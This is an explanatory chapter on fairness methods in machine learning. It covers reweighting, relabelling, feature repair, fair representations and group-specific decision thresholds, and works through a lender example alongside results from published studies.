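Weights can lose all effect in a neural network large enough to fit every training record. Training minimises the weighted sum of the errors, so a weight of 1.6 matters only while there is an error to multiply. Once the network classifies every record correctly and confidently, all the errors are close to zero, whatever their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern across a range of networks and datasets. The weights changed the model early in training, but the effect faded if the network could separate the training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show this in a small experiment with handwritten digits, where two digits had 100 training images each and two had 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the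 common digits apart by step 40 but did not distinguish the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four digits together and learned them by about step 70. In their mathematical model of such a network, training reaches the same solution with or without weights.

These experiments weighted classes rather than combinations of group and outcome, but the weighted errors are calculated in the same way. Developers can stop training early, or use regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so prevents a perfect fit. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfying because nobody knows how much regularisation corresponds to the intended weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) adds that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used one family of error measures, including the usual one for classification, so a different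 measure might avoid the failure.

Copying a record has the same effect as doubling its weight, so oversampling should have the same weakness. Relabelling should not, since a network that fits its training data perfectly also fits the changed labels. Results from Kamiran and Calders agree with this. They relabelled data for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the k most similar records. The gap between groups was smallest when k was small and each record had a large influence, though accuracy was also lower.

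### Who pays for the smaller gap

Weights that do take effect can narrow a gap between groups by making one group worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulated medical data, where a positive prediction means that a patient has a condition. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six scenarios. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The condition affected about 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. All the labels were accurate. They trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested them on separate data.

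When prevalence differed between the groups, reweighting roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. It also narrowed the gap in false negative rates, the share of people with the condition whom the model misses. When group A was a minority with the higher prevalence, this gap shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points with logistic regression. But about three-quarters of that reduction came from the model missing more people in group A, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%.

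| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 members of A, the figures in the top row correspond to about 16 more missed cases in A and about 17 fewer in B. The total number of missed cases hardly changes, and overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition. A hospital that checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the weights had improved fairness with no downside.

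Small groups lose more because reweighting shifts their scores further. Ionescu and colleagues show that, in a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighting moves each group's predictions towards the overall base rate, which is always closer to the base rate of the larger group. The lender's weights multiply the predicted odds of repayment by 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds, for everyone in A, and by 1.6/0.8, or 2, for everyone in B, the smaller group. With a 50% threshold on the new scores, the lender would approve members of A whose original score was above 60% and members of B whose original score was above 33%. In effect, the lender has set separate thresholds for the two groups without choosing either. The larger shift favours the smaller group here because that group has the lower base rate, but in the medical simulation it went against the minority.

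The other classifiers showed the same pattern, with the minority's false negative rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The neural network's rise of 5.8 points was close to that of logistic regression, so weights can still matter in a neural network, at least in a small one trained on noisy data. The decision tree did worst on the measure that reweighting was supposed to improve, because reweighting created a 4.3-point gap in false negative rates where there had been almost none.

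The simulation was deliberately simple. No other feature was related to group membership, so there were no proxies for it. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effect may differ when a model is not given the sensitive attribute. They also tested only one threshold and no competing method.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show why accurate labels matter. If a minority group has more cases and doctors record them all, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and more women go untreated. But women from racial and ethnic minorities in the US are less likely to be screened for it. If doctors miss many of their cases, the group's prevalence will look low in the records. Reweighting then raises the group's predicted risk, which partly corrects the error.

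This kind of error is called label bias. The recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. The lender's records could have this problem too. Suppose half of group B would have repaid, as in group A, but the lender called in B's loans after one late payment while giving A's borrowers time to catch up. The records would still show 100 repayers and 300 defaulters in B, just as they would if the lender had treated everyone alike and only a quarter of B had repaid.

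Reweighting sets the rate for both groups to 40%, whether the true rate in B is 25% or 50%. If it is 25%, the weights make the model overestimate B and underestimate A. If it is 50%, they move B closer to the truth, from 25% to 40%, but still move A away from it. Nobody can tell from the records alone which case applies. A difference between groups may also be neither an error nor an injustice. Kamiran and Calders give a car insurance example in which more men than women have had several accidents. They consider it acceptable for an insurer to base its decisions on past accidents even if it then refuses more men than women, but their methods would remove that difference as well.

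Collecting or copying more records from a disadvantaged group does not help if their labels are biased, and can be worse than having no records from the group. Ceccon and colleagues compared under-representation with label bias. They first removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept them in the test data. Even removing the whole group changed the gap in true positive rates by 7 points or less in seven of eight tests. They then corrupted a fifth of the group's favourable labels. In six of the eight tests, a model trained on no one from the group now had a smaller gap than a model trained on everyone, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

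A developer needs evidence from outside the training data to find out how many labels are wrong. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an audit study, in which researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in the characteristic under study. The audit covered 40,208 résumés sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work such as retail sales and security, with applicants' ages varied at random. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, the callback rates should have been equal, so the difference measures discrimination.

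Sariola and colleagues first applied a common form of resampling. They randomly deleted training records of older applicants who got no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then trained a random forest and a neural network to select the top 16% of applicants. To measure fairness, they compared false positive rates, which are higher for the age group that the model favours.

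They calculated these rates twice, once with the employers' decisions as labels and once with repaired labels. The repair resembles massaging but chooses the records differently. A model estimates each applicant's chance of a callback at either age. The procedure then changes the labels that were most probably due to the applicant's age, until the two age groups have equal callback rates.

| Training data and model | Gap against older applicants, employers' labels | Gap, repaired labels |
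|---|---|---|
| Resampled, random forest | −3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Resampled, neural network | not given in the text | 9.5 points |
| Repaired, random forest | not applicable | 1.7 points |

The resampled random forest slightly favoured older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but discriminated against them when measured against the repaired labels. The neural network had a gap of almost 10 points on the repaired labels. Deleting records had equalised the callback rates, but some of the younger applicants who remained in the data had received callbacks because of their age. Training on repaired labels cut the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its AUC by about one point.

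The exact sizes deserve some caution because the audit shows how many labels to change but not which ones, so the repaired labels are estimates. Sariola and colleagues also used the same repair method to improve the training data and to judge the result, and their models were weak, with AUCs below 0.6 on the original data. But the conclusion that the employers' labels hide discrimination does not depend on the repair, because the audit found the discrimination by randomisation.

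Ordinary hiring data would be even harder to interpret, since real applicants of different ages also differ in other ways. Sariola and colleagues simulated such differences by resampling the audit data until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that makes callbacks more likely. The neural network's measured gap then ranged from 11 points in favour of older applicants with the employers' labels to 27 points against them with repaired labels.

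An audit study can reveal bias in labels that record someone's decision, such as a callback or a loan approval. It cannot check whether a lender recorded repayment fairly, because its fictitious borrowers never repay or default.

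## Repairing feature values and learning neutral representations

Reweighting and relabelling don't change the features, which is why the lender's income-based model still approved far more of group A than of group B. Other pre-processing methods change the features so that a person's group is harder to infer from their income or branch.

### The disparate impact remover

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, replace each value with one that is common to everybody at the same rank within their own group. Suppose the 70th percentile of income is 50,000 in A and 40,000 in B. Full repair records an income of 45,000 for people at that rank in either group. For a person in group g with value x,

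repaired x = Q(F_g(x))

where F_g(x) is the person's rank in their group and Q(u) is the median, across groups, of the values at rank u. With two groups the median is the midpoint. A developer can also move values only part of the way:

partly repaired x = (1 − λ) × x + λ × (fully repaired x)

Half repair (λ = 0.5) turns 50,000 into 47,500 and 40,000 into 42,500. Full repair gives the feature the same distribution in every group, so that feature alone doesn't help anyone guess a person's group. It also keeps everyone in the same order within their group.

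The repair can make the lender's income-based model less accurate. The model's only feature is whether a borrower has a high income, as half of A and a fifth of B do. If the repair ranks people with the same value at random, it creates three income levels, with 20% of each group at the top, 30% in the middle and 50% at the bottom. The middle level contains 180 high earners from A, of whom about 144 repaid, and 120 low earners from B, of whom about 19 repaid. Overall, 54% of them repaid, so a model with a 50% threshold approves them all. Both groups now have a 50% approval rate, but of the 120 extra borrowers approved in B, about 19 repay and 101 default. Accuracy in B falls from 80% to 59%. Using exact incomes would probably reduce accuracy less, because the repair would then move up the best-paid of B's low earners instead of a random selection.

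On real data, Feldman and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy from repair varied greatly. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on people with the outcome and its accuracy on people without it, so that guessing scores 50%. On the Adult census data, full repair by sex lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German credit data, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

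The formula contains g, so the lender needs to know each new applicant's group to repair their income, even though the model never receives the group as an input. The repair works only on values with a natural order, and Feldman and colleagues dropped features such as occupation from their experiments.

It also treats features one at a time, so it doesn't change features that reveal the group only in combination. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove more generally that features that give no opportunity to discriminate when used separately can allow complete discrimination when combined.

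### Removing correlation

A simpler method, available in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, removes only the linear relationship between features and group. Code the group as s = 1 for A and s = 0 for B, and write s̄ for its average. The correlation remover replaces x with

x − b(s − s̄), where b = Cov(x, s) / Var(s)

If average income is 50,000 in A and 40,000 in B, then b is 10,000. The lender's s̄ is 0.6, so the method subtracts 4,000 from every income in A and adds 6,000 to every income in B, and both averages become 46,000. This adjustment is a linear projection. It makes the smallest sum of squared changes to the data of any adjustment that brings the correlation with group to zero.

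Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Feldman and colleagues illustrate their method with invented test scores, in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100 and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The correlation remover would align the averages, but nearly all the very high and very low scores would still belong to women, and a flexible model could learn this pattern. Feldman and colleagues' full repair also equalizes the spread, giving both groups a standard deviation of 75.

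Equalising averages can also discard useful information. It did so in the college admissions simulation by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, and the resulting class had fewer Black students than the one chosen by a model that used race.

### Learning a new representation

Instead of editing each feature, a developer can train an algorithm to find a new description of each person, called a representation. Rich Zemel and colleagues proposed a method in 2013 called learned fair representations. It describes everyone as a mixture of a small number of prototypes, which are typical profiles that the algorithm invents. Let m_k(x) be the weight of prototype k in the description of a person with features x. The weights for each person add up to 1, and nearer prototypes get larger weights. The algorithm minimises

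a × L_parity + b × L_features + c × L_outcome

where the developer chooses a, b and c. The three terms are:

L_parity = Σ_k | average of m_k in A − average of m_k in B |

L_features = Σ_i ‖ x_i − Σ_k m_k(x_i) v_k ‖²

L_outcome = −Σ_i [ y_i log ŷ_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − ŷ_i) ], with ŷ_i = Σ_k m_k(x_i) w_k

The parity term is zero when each prototype is equally common in both groups. The features term is small when the mixture of prototype features, where v_k is the features of prototype k, closely reproduces a person's original record. The outcome term is small when the predictions ŷ, which mix the prototypes' predicted chances of repayment w_k, match the recorded outcomes.

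Suppose there are two prototypes with repayment chances of 80% and 20%, and the first has an average weight of 40% in both groups. The average score in each group is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 44%. A threshold can still produce unequal approval rates if the scores are more spread out in one group. And if a is too large, the algorithm can reduce the parity term to zero by giving everyone the same mixture of prototypes, which makes it impossible to predict who is more likely to repay.

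Flavio Calmon and colleagues introduced optimized pre-processing in 2017. It changes features and outcomes together, at random, with probabilities that depend on a person's original record and group. Write X̂ and Ŷ for the new features and outcome. The method chooses the probabilities that minimise

distance between the distributions of (X̂, Ŷ) and (X, Y)

subject to two conditions:

| P(Ŷ = y | G = g) / T(y) − 1 | ≤ ε, for every group g and outcome y

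E[ cost of changing (x, y) into (X̂, Ŷ) | x, y, g ] ≤ c, for every original record

Minimising the objective keeps the new dataset as a whole similar to the old one. The condition with ε limits discrimination by keeping each group's outcome rates near a target T. If the lender sets a target repayment rate of 40% and ε = 0.1, the new rate in each group must be between 36% and 44%. The condition with c limits large changes to individuals' data. The developer sets the penalty for each change, which might be small for moving someone to the next income band and very large for changing their age by 20 years.

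This gives the developer more explicit control than Zemel's method, but the number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five values each have almost 10 million combinations, so this method suits data with a few coarse features.

### Releasing data to other users

A hospital or credit bureau cannot supervise every model that others build from the data it shares. If it could clean the data once, users could train any model on them without knowing anything about fairness. Zemel and colleagues had this in mind when they proposed that their representations could make any classification algorithm fair.

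Feldman and colleagues offer a test that a data owner can run before release. It requires no access to the users' models. The owner tries to predict group membership from the features and calculates the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. Let β be the approval rate in the disadvantaged group. A model that fails the four-fifths rule must approve more than 1.25β of the other group. Anyone who guessed group membership from the model's decisions would then have a balanced error rate below

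(1 − 1.25β + β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

So if even the best predictor of group membership has an error rate above this limit, every model that is built on the data and approves at least β of the disadvantaged group must satisfy the rule. For the lender, β is 20%, which gives a limit of 47.5%. Guessing that approved people belong to A and refused people to B is wrong for half of A and a fifth of B. The average error is 35%, which is below the limit, so the lender's data fail the test.

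Lechner and colleagues prove that no such guarantee can cover every later use. They call a representation fair if every classifier built on it is fair, even one built by a user who wants to discriminate. Unless the released data are the same for everyone, some classifier will approve some people and refuse others. There will always be people in one group whom it approves and people in the other whom it refuses. If only those people apply, the approval rates are 100% and 0%.

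This is an extreme case, because the theorem allows the population to change without limit. If the applicants in each group differed by a tenth from those the data owner planned for, each approval rate could move by at most 10 percentage points, so a gap of zero could grow to at most 20. Lechner and colleagues agree that a representation can guarantee demographic parity when its designer knows the population and that population stays fixed. They doubt that this happens often, since the applicants to a bank or university differ between branches, courses and years.

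Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the outcome that each user of the data predicts. If the same released data allow perfect predictions of who will repay a loan and who will crash a car, an insurer that wanted to discriminate could set premiums using the loan predictions. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for two different tasks, the data cannot guarantee equalized odds in both unless the groups have equal base rates in both. This holds even if the population never changes.

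The theorem assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks and a user who may choose any classifier. A user who wanted only accuracy would choose the perfect classifier for their own task, which satisfies equalized odds. The theorem concerns exact fairness, so it does not contradict *Fair Representation* (2021), which argues that a representation can approximately satisfy several fairness measures for unknown tasks. That paper achieves exact fairness only when the measures do not conflict.

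### Cleaning data for one known task

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, tailor the data to a known prediction task instead of trying to serve every task. They assume that the data owner knows which outcome users will predict but not which type of model they will train. They argue that pre-processing enforces fairness whatever a user intends, but their proofs cover only users who train the most accurate model they can, not those who set out to discriminate.

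Their criticism of the earlier methods is that removing every trace of group from the data goes further than necessary. They measure dependence by the maximal correlation ρ, the largest correlation obtainable between any function of one variable and any function of another. It is zero only if the two are independent. For any model h,

ρ(h(X), G) ≤ ρ(X, G)

A model's predictions can therefore never depend on group more than its features do, and they may depend on it much less. Height reveals a lot about sex, but if it has no bearing on repayment, a lender gains little fairness by changing it. Sohn and colleagues look for the transformation of the data that minimises

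prediction error of h + λ × ρ(h(X̂), G)

where h is the most accurate model trained on the transformed data, and λ sets the importance of fairness. Two limits restrict how far features and outcomes may move. The algorithm alternates between training h and adjusting the transformation, so it uses an in-training penalty to produce data for other people's models.

The paper proves bounds on how much of the fairness gain carries over to a user's model. The bounds require that h come from a family of models broad enough to include the user's model, and that small changes in the features never cause large jumps in predictions. Tree-based models can break the second condition. The data owner must also transform each new applicant's features, which again requires knowing the applicant's group.

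Sohn and colleagues tested the method on Adult and two other census datasets, with five types of user model. It generally gave slightly better combinations of accuracy and demographic parity than four other pre-processing methods, including reweighting and *TabFairGAN* (2021), which generates synthetic records. Reweighting did well with gradient boosting but worse with the other four models. Sohn and colleagues also compared their method with two in-training methods, one of which penalised the same maximal correlation. The in-training methods had a slight advantage overall, which the researchers expected because such methods adjust the final model directly.

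Letting the transformation change outcomes as well as features can make the results look better than they are. On public health insurance data, a neural network's AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.804 when the transformation could alter outcomes. But the higher figure measures how well the network predicts the altered outcomes, and Sohn and colleagues warn that training on altered outcomes reduces accuracy on the real ones.

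In their experiment with photographs of faces, the model had to recognise blond hair. Without intervention, it found 66% of blond men and 94% of blond women. The transformation visibly lightened men's hair and darkened women's. At the strongest setting, the model found 78% of blond men and 92% of blond women, but its false positive rate for men rose from 4% to 9%. Most of the gain carried over to a smaller network trained on the altered images. An earlier method called FAAP, which alters images to suit one fixed network, made that network fairer but did not reliably improve the smaller one.

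### Benchmarks

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduces FairPrep, a benchmark for comparing pre-processing methods. FairPrep covers five datasets, with published results for three. The ratio below is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive labels divided by the other group's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Method | Adult: ratio | Adult: positive labels | COMPAS: ratio | COMPAS: positive labels | German credit: ratio | German credit: positive labels |
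|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 11,687 | 0.79 | 2,795 | 0.90 | 700 |
| Reweighting | 1.00 | 11,687 | 1.00 | 2,795 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.36 | 11,687 | 0.79 | 2,795 | 0.90 | 700 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.60 | 4,664 | 0.79 | 161 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.82 | 12,330 | 0.91 | 2,793 | 0.93 | 694 |

These figures describe the training labels before anyone trains a model, so some of the comparisons are misleading. Reweighting scores 1.00 because its formula sets this ratio to 1. The disparate impact remover does not change the labels, so it cannot change the ratio. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the remover's transformation is not enough to correct entrenched disparities, but the table does not test that.

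The table shows more about the two methods that rewrite labels, learned fair representations and optimized pre-processing. Learned fair representations gave everyone in the German credit data a positive label and nearly everyone in COMPAS a negative one. On Adult, it lowered the share of positive labels in both groups, from about 30% to 11% in the better-off group and from 11% to 6% in the disadvantaged group. Optimized pre-processing raised the disadvantaged group's share from 11% to 22% and lowered the better-off group's only from 30% to 27%.

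Oldfield and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the Adult data with and without reweighting. At thresholds from 1% to 99%, the reweighted model had smaller gaps on most measures and similar balanced accuracy.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a larger benchmark from July 2026, tested models trained on synthetic data with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what is released. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 at ε = 0.05 and 2.7 at ε = 1. The noise added to produce such data can hide patterns in small groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used Adult, COMPAS, Utah income data and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They tried eight fairness methods at 12 levels of privacy, with three types of model and 20 random repetitions, and measured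 the results on real records.

Reweighting was the most stable of the three pre-processing methods. It narrowed the gap in approval rates with a moderate loss of accuracy, but did less for the gap in true positive rates. Learned fair representations often brought both gaps close to zero, but lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS, the method sometimes gave every record the same label, so no model could be trained on the result. FairPrep reports the same failure on the German credit data without any privacy noise, so noise cannot be the only cause.

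The disparate impact remover made almost no difference. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the method's requirements. They replaced categories such as occupation with arbitrary whole numbers, so a midpoint between two occupation codes has no meaning. Their result is a reason not to use the method on unsuitable data, but it does not contradict the gains Feldman and colleagues found with ordered features.

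Angelozzi and Arcolezi also used the benchmark to compare stages of intervention. They scored each model by weighting its accuracy (or F1, another measure of performance) and its fairness gap equally, then took the best method at each stage. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 73% of 11,088 comparisons and in-training constraints in 79%. In-training constraints preserved accuracy well but narrowed the fairness gaps less. The ranking depends on the measures chosen. Across all the interventions, the gap between groups shrank by an average of 12 points for true positive rates and 9 for approval rates, but grew by 2 for accuracy.

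Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned post-processing on real records, which seemed to give it an advantage over the other methods, which had only synthetic records. When they repeated the test using private synthetic records for tuning, the same two post-processing methods still performed best. Both use each person's group to adjust the decision, whereas reweighting needs the group only for the training records.

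## Setting decision thresholds by group

A lender can change how it turns a model's outputs into decisions without changing the data or the model. The classifier in the running example has higher true and false positive rates for group A than for group B. Hardt and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes each rate equal across the two groups while adding as few errors as possible. The algorithm uses each applicant's group, which some laws restrict.

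### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

The algorithm builds a derived predictor, a rule that may use only the original output, the person's group and a random draw. If the original output is a yes or a no, the lender chooses two numbers for each group. One is the share k of approvals that it keeps, and the other is the share m of refusals that it reverses. It picks the people at random in both cases. The new rates are

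new TPR = k × TPR + m × (1 − TPR)
new FPR = k × FPR + m × (1 − FPR)

In group A, setting k = 1 and m = 0 keeps the original FPR of 20% and TPR of 80%. Setting both to 0 refuses everyone, and setting both to 1 approves everyone. Setting k = 0 and m = 1 reverses every decision, which gives an FPR of 80% and a TPR of 20%. On a graph of TPR against FPR, these four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the lender can reach any point inside it. Group B's parallelogram has corners at (0%, 0%), (10%, 50%), (100%, 100%) and (90%, 50%). Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so their shared point must lie inside both parallelograms.

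The number of errors and the fairness conditions are all linear in the four numbers, which makes this a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, the lender must

minimise 300(1 − TPR_A) + 300 FPR_A + 100(1 − TPR_B) + 300 FPR_B
subject to TPR_A = TPR_B and FPR_A = FPR_B

with k and m between 0 and 1 in each group. The best point is where the upper edges of the parallelograms cross. Along A's edge, TPR = 4 × FPR. Along B's, TPR = 0.5 + (5/9)(FPR − 0.1). They meet at an FPR of 4/31 and a TPR of 16/31. To get there, the lender keeps 20/31 of A's approvals at random and approves 1/31 of B's refusals.

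| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 300 | 194 | 80 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| Errors | 120 | 184 | 80 | 87 |

Total errors rise from 200 to 271. About 106 people in group A lose their loans, and 85 of them would have repaid. About 10 people in group B gain a loan, and one or two of them repay. The lender closes a 30-point gap in true positive rates, but 28 of those points come from refusing people in group A who would have repaid.

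Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positives, but that hardly helps here. The solution with the fewest errors, 268, is to refuse 37.5% of A's approved applicants and change nothing in B, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 50%. Raising B's rate to A's 80% instead would mean approving 60% of B's refused applicants (30 repayers and 162 defaulters), for a total of 332 errors.

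### Adjusting thresholds on a score

These corrections add many errors because the lender cannot tell which of its decisions were close. Reversing the best decision about someone with a chance r of repaying adds |2r − 1| expected errors. People the classifier approved in A repay 80% of the time, so each random refusal adds 0.6 expected errors. People it refused in B repay 15.6% of the time, so each random approval adds 0.69. Reversing a decision about someone with a 55% chance of repaying would add only 0.1.

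Suppose the classifier's decisions came from a calibrated score with a 50% threshold, and the lender can see the score.

| Group | Score | Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| B | 62.5% | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| B | 10% | 260 | 26 | 234 |

The lender can now start by changing decisions for people in A with a score of 60% and people in B with a score of 40%, where each change adds only 0.2 errors. To achieve equal opportunity, it approves everyone in B with a score of 40% and refuses 30 of the 100 people in A with a score of 60%. The true positive rate becomes 74% in both groups.

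| Rule | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold for everyone | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| Equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions | 52% | 52% | 13% | 13% | 271 |
| Equal opportunity from yes-or-no decisions | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 10% | 268 |
| Equalized odds from scores | 74% | 74% | 22% | 22% | 236 |
| Equal opportunity from scores | 74% | 74% | 16% | 22% | 218 |

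The lender still needs a lottery to pick 30 people out of 100 with the same score. If scores varied continuously, it could raise A's threshold slightly instead. Hardt and colleagues show that with continuous scores, one fixed threshold per group is always enough for equal opportunity.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups. Each threshold gives one pair of these rates, and plotting the pairs for every threshold produces a group's ROC curve. With one fixed threshold per group, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves cross. Elsewhere, the lender has to move the rates for the group with the more informative score below its ROC curve. It can do this by setting two thresholds for that group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one and drawing lots for those in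 between.

In the example, B's curve lies below A's at every useful point. The lender therefore has to make worse decisions about A than it could, with more wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. One way is to refuse 26 of A's 300 approved applicants at random and approve 14 of the 300 refused ones.

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, treating people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. They assumed that lending breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the profit that the most profitable thresholds would have earned, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under a single threshold, but more likely to qualify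 under demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost so much because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and the rule does not let the lender use that extra accuracy. The profits were calculated from old scores and do not show how borrowers or lenders would react to new thresholds.

### Why thresholds are the best rule

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that setting a threshold for each group is the best way to satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates. They measure success by adding r − c for every positive decision, where r is the person's chance of the outcome and c is the cost of the decision.

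Demographic parity is the simple case. If the lender has to approve 35% of each group, it does best to approve the 35% with the highest scores. The lowest approved score in each of the two groups is that group's threshold.

A swapping argument is needed to show that thresholds are optimal under conditions on error rates. Suppose the lender approves 100 people in B with a 40% chance of repaying while refusing 50 others in B with an 80% chance. Both sets contain 40 repayers, so swapping them leaves B's true positive rate unchanged but reduces the number of defaulters approved from 60 to 10. The lender can keep swapping until everyone it approves in B has a higher score than everyone it refuses there, which amounts to setting a threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a swap of this kind for false positive rates. They add that thresholds remain optimal if the rates may differ by a fixed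 margin.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, handle approximate fairness by subtracting a penalty for the gap between groups. For demographic parity, their best rule approves a person if

r(x) > c + λ × (a(x) − q)

where a(x) is the chance that someone with features x belongs to group A, q is A's share of all applicants, and λ sets the weight of fairness. If the lender knows each person's group, a(x) is 1 or 0 and the rule becomes one threshold per group. With c = 50%, q = 60% and λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 58% for A and 38% for B. B's moves further because B is smaller, so each extra approval there raises its approval rate more.

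If the lender knows only an applicant's branch, the same formula gives a threshold of about 57% at branch 1, where most applicants belong to A, and 41% at branch 2. The lender can change λ without retraining the model.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends the result to limits on the gap between groups in true positive or false positive rates. It uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms.

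"Best" here means best by the decision-maker's own measure, and it can still involve a large sacrifice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested this using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, where the positive decision is to detain someone before trial. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

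Thresholds that equalized detention rates between the two groups raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and 17% of those detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. With thresholds that equalized false positive rates, the figures were 7% and 14%. The study uses arrests to measure crime, which they may not reflect equally well in both groups, and its measure of success leaves out long-term effects.

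The same study raises the principled objection that group thresholds treat two people with the same risk differently, whereas a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a single threshold usually produces unequal rates even if the groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people at the extremes.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies fairness measures that compare one average per group, such as the approval rate or the average benefit people receive. It proves that the best trade-offs between fairness and performance always use fixed thresholds, but some approve the people *below* the threshold. For example, a lender required to match repayment rates among approved people could lower group A's 80% repayment rate by choosing A's weaker applicants over its stronger ones. The theorem does not cover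 equalized odds, which compares two rates at once, so it does not contradict the need for lotteries there.

### Reject option classification

Reject option classification is an older way to reach group thresholds. Like preferential sampling, it assumes that discrimination mostly decides borderline cases. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, picture a biased decision-maker who adds a little to the merit scores of the favoured group and subtracts a little from those of the other. The method therefore sets aside the classifier's decisions in a band around 50%. *The more the merrier* (2025) writes the band as

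max(r, 1 − r) < θ

Inside the band, the method approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the favoured one. Outside it, the original decisions stand.

With θ = 0.61, the band runs from 39% to 61%. The lender approves the 60 people in B with a score of 40% and refuses the 100 people in A with a score of 60%. Approval rates become 33% in A and 35% in B, which closes almost all of the original 30-point gap. Errors rise only from 200 to 232. But the true positive rate is now 60% in A and 74% in B, so the gap in equal opportunity now favours B instead of A.

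The band is equivalent to a threshold of 61% for A and 39% for B. Under Menon and Williamson's formula, moving both thresholds by the same amount is optimal only when the groups are the same size. The AIF360 toolkit varies the centre of the band as well as its width. By default, it tries 100 centres and 50 widths and aims for a gap in approval rates of no more than 5 percentage points.

Kamiran and colleagues also propose versions that do not depend only on the score. One sets aside cases on which several classifiers disagree, as a panel of experts might reconsider a split decision. Another compares a person's treatment with that of similar people, following a procedure courts use to test for discrimination.

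The reasoning behind all of them assumes that the records are biased. If the lender's records are accurate, the band contains people whose chances really are uncertain, and approving B's members there doesn't correct a past injustice. It may still be a reasonable policy, but it needs a different justification.

### Levelling down

The correction based on yes-or-no decisions is an example of levelling down, because about 85 people in group A who would repay lose their loans and group B gains almost nothing. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that developers routinely level down because their tools measure only the gap between groups.

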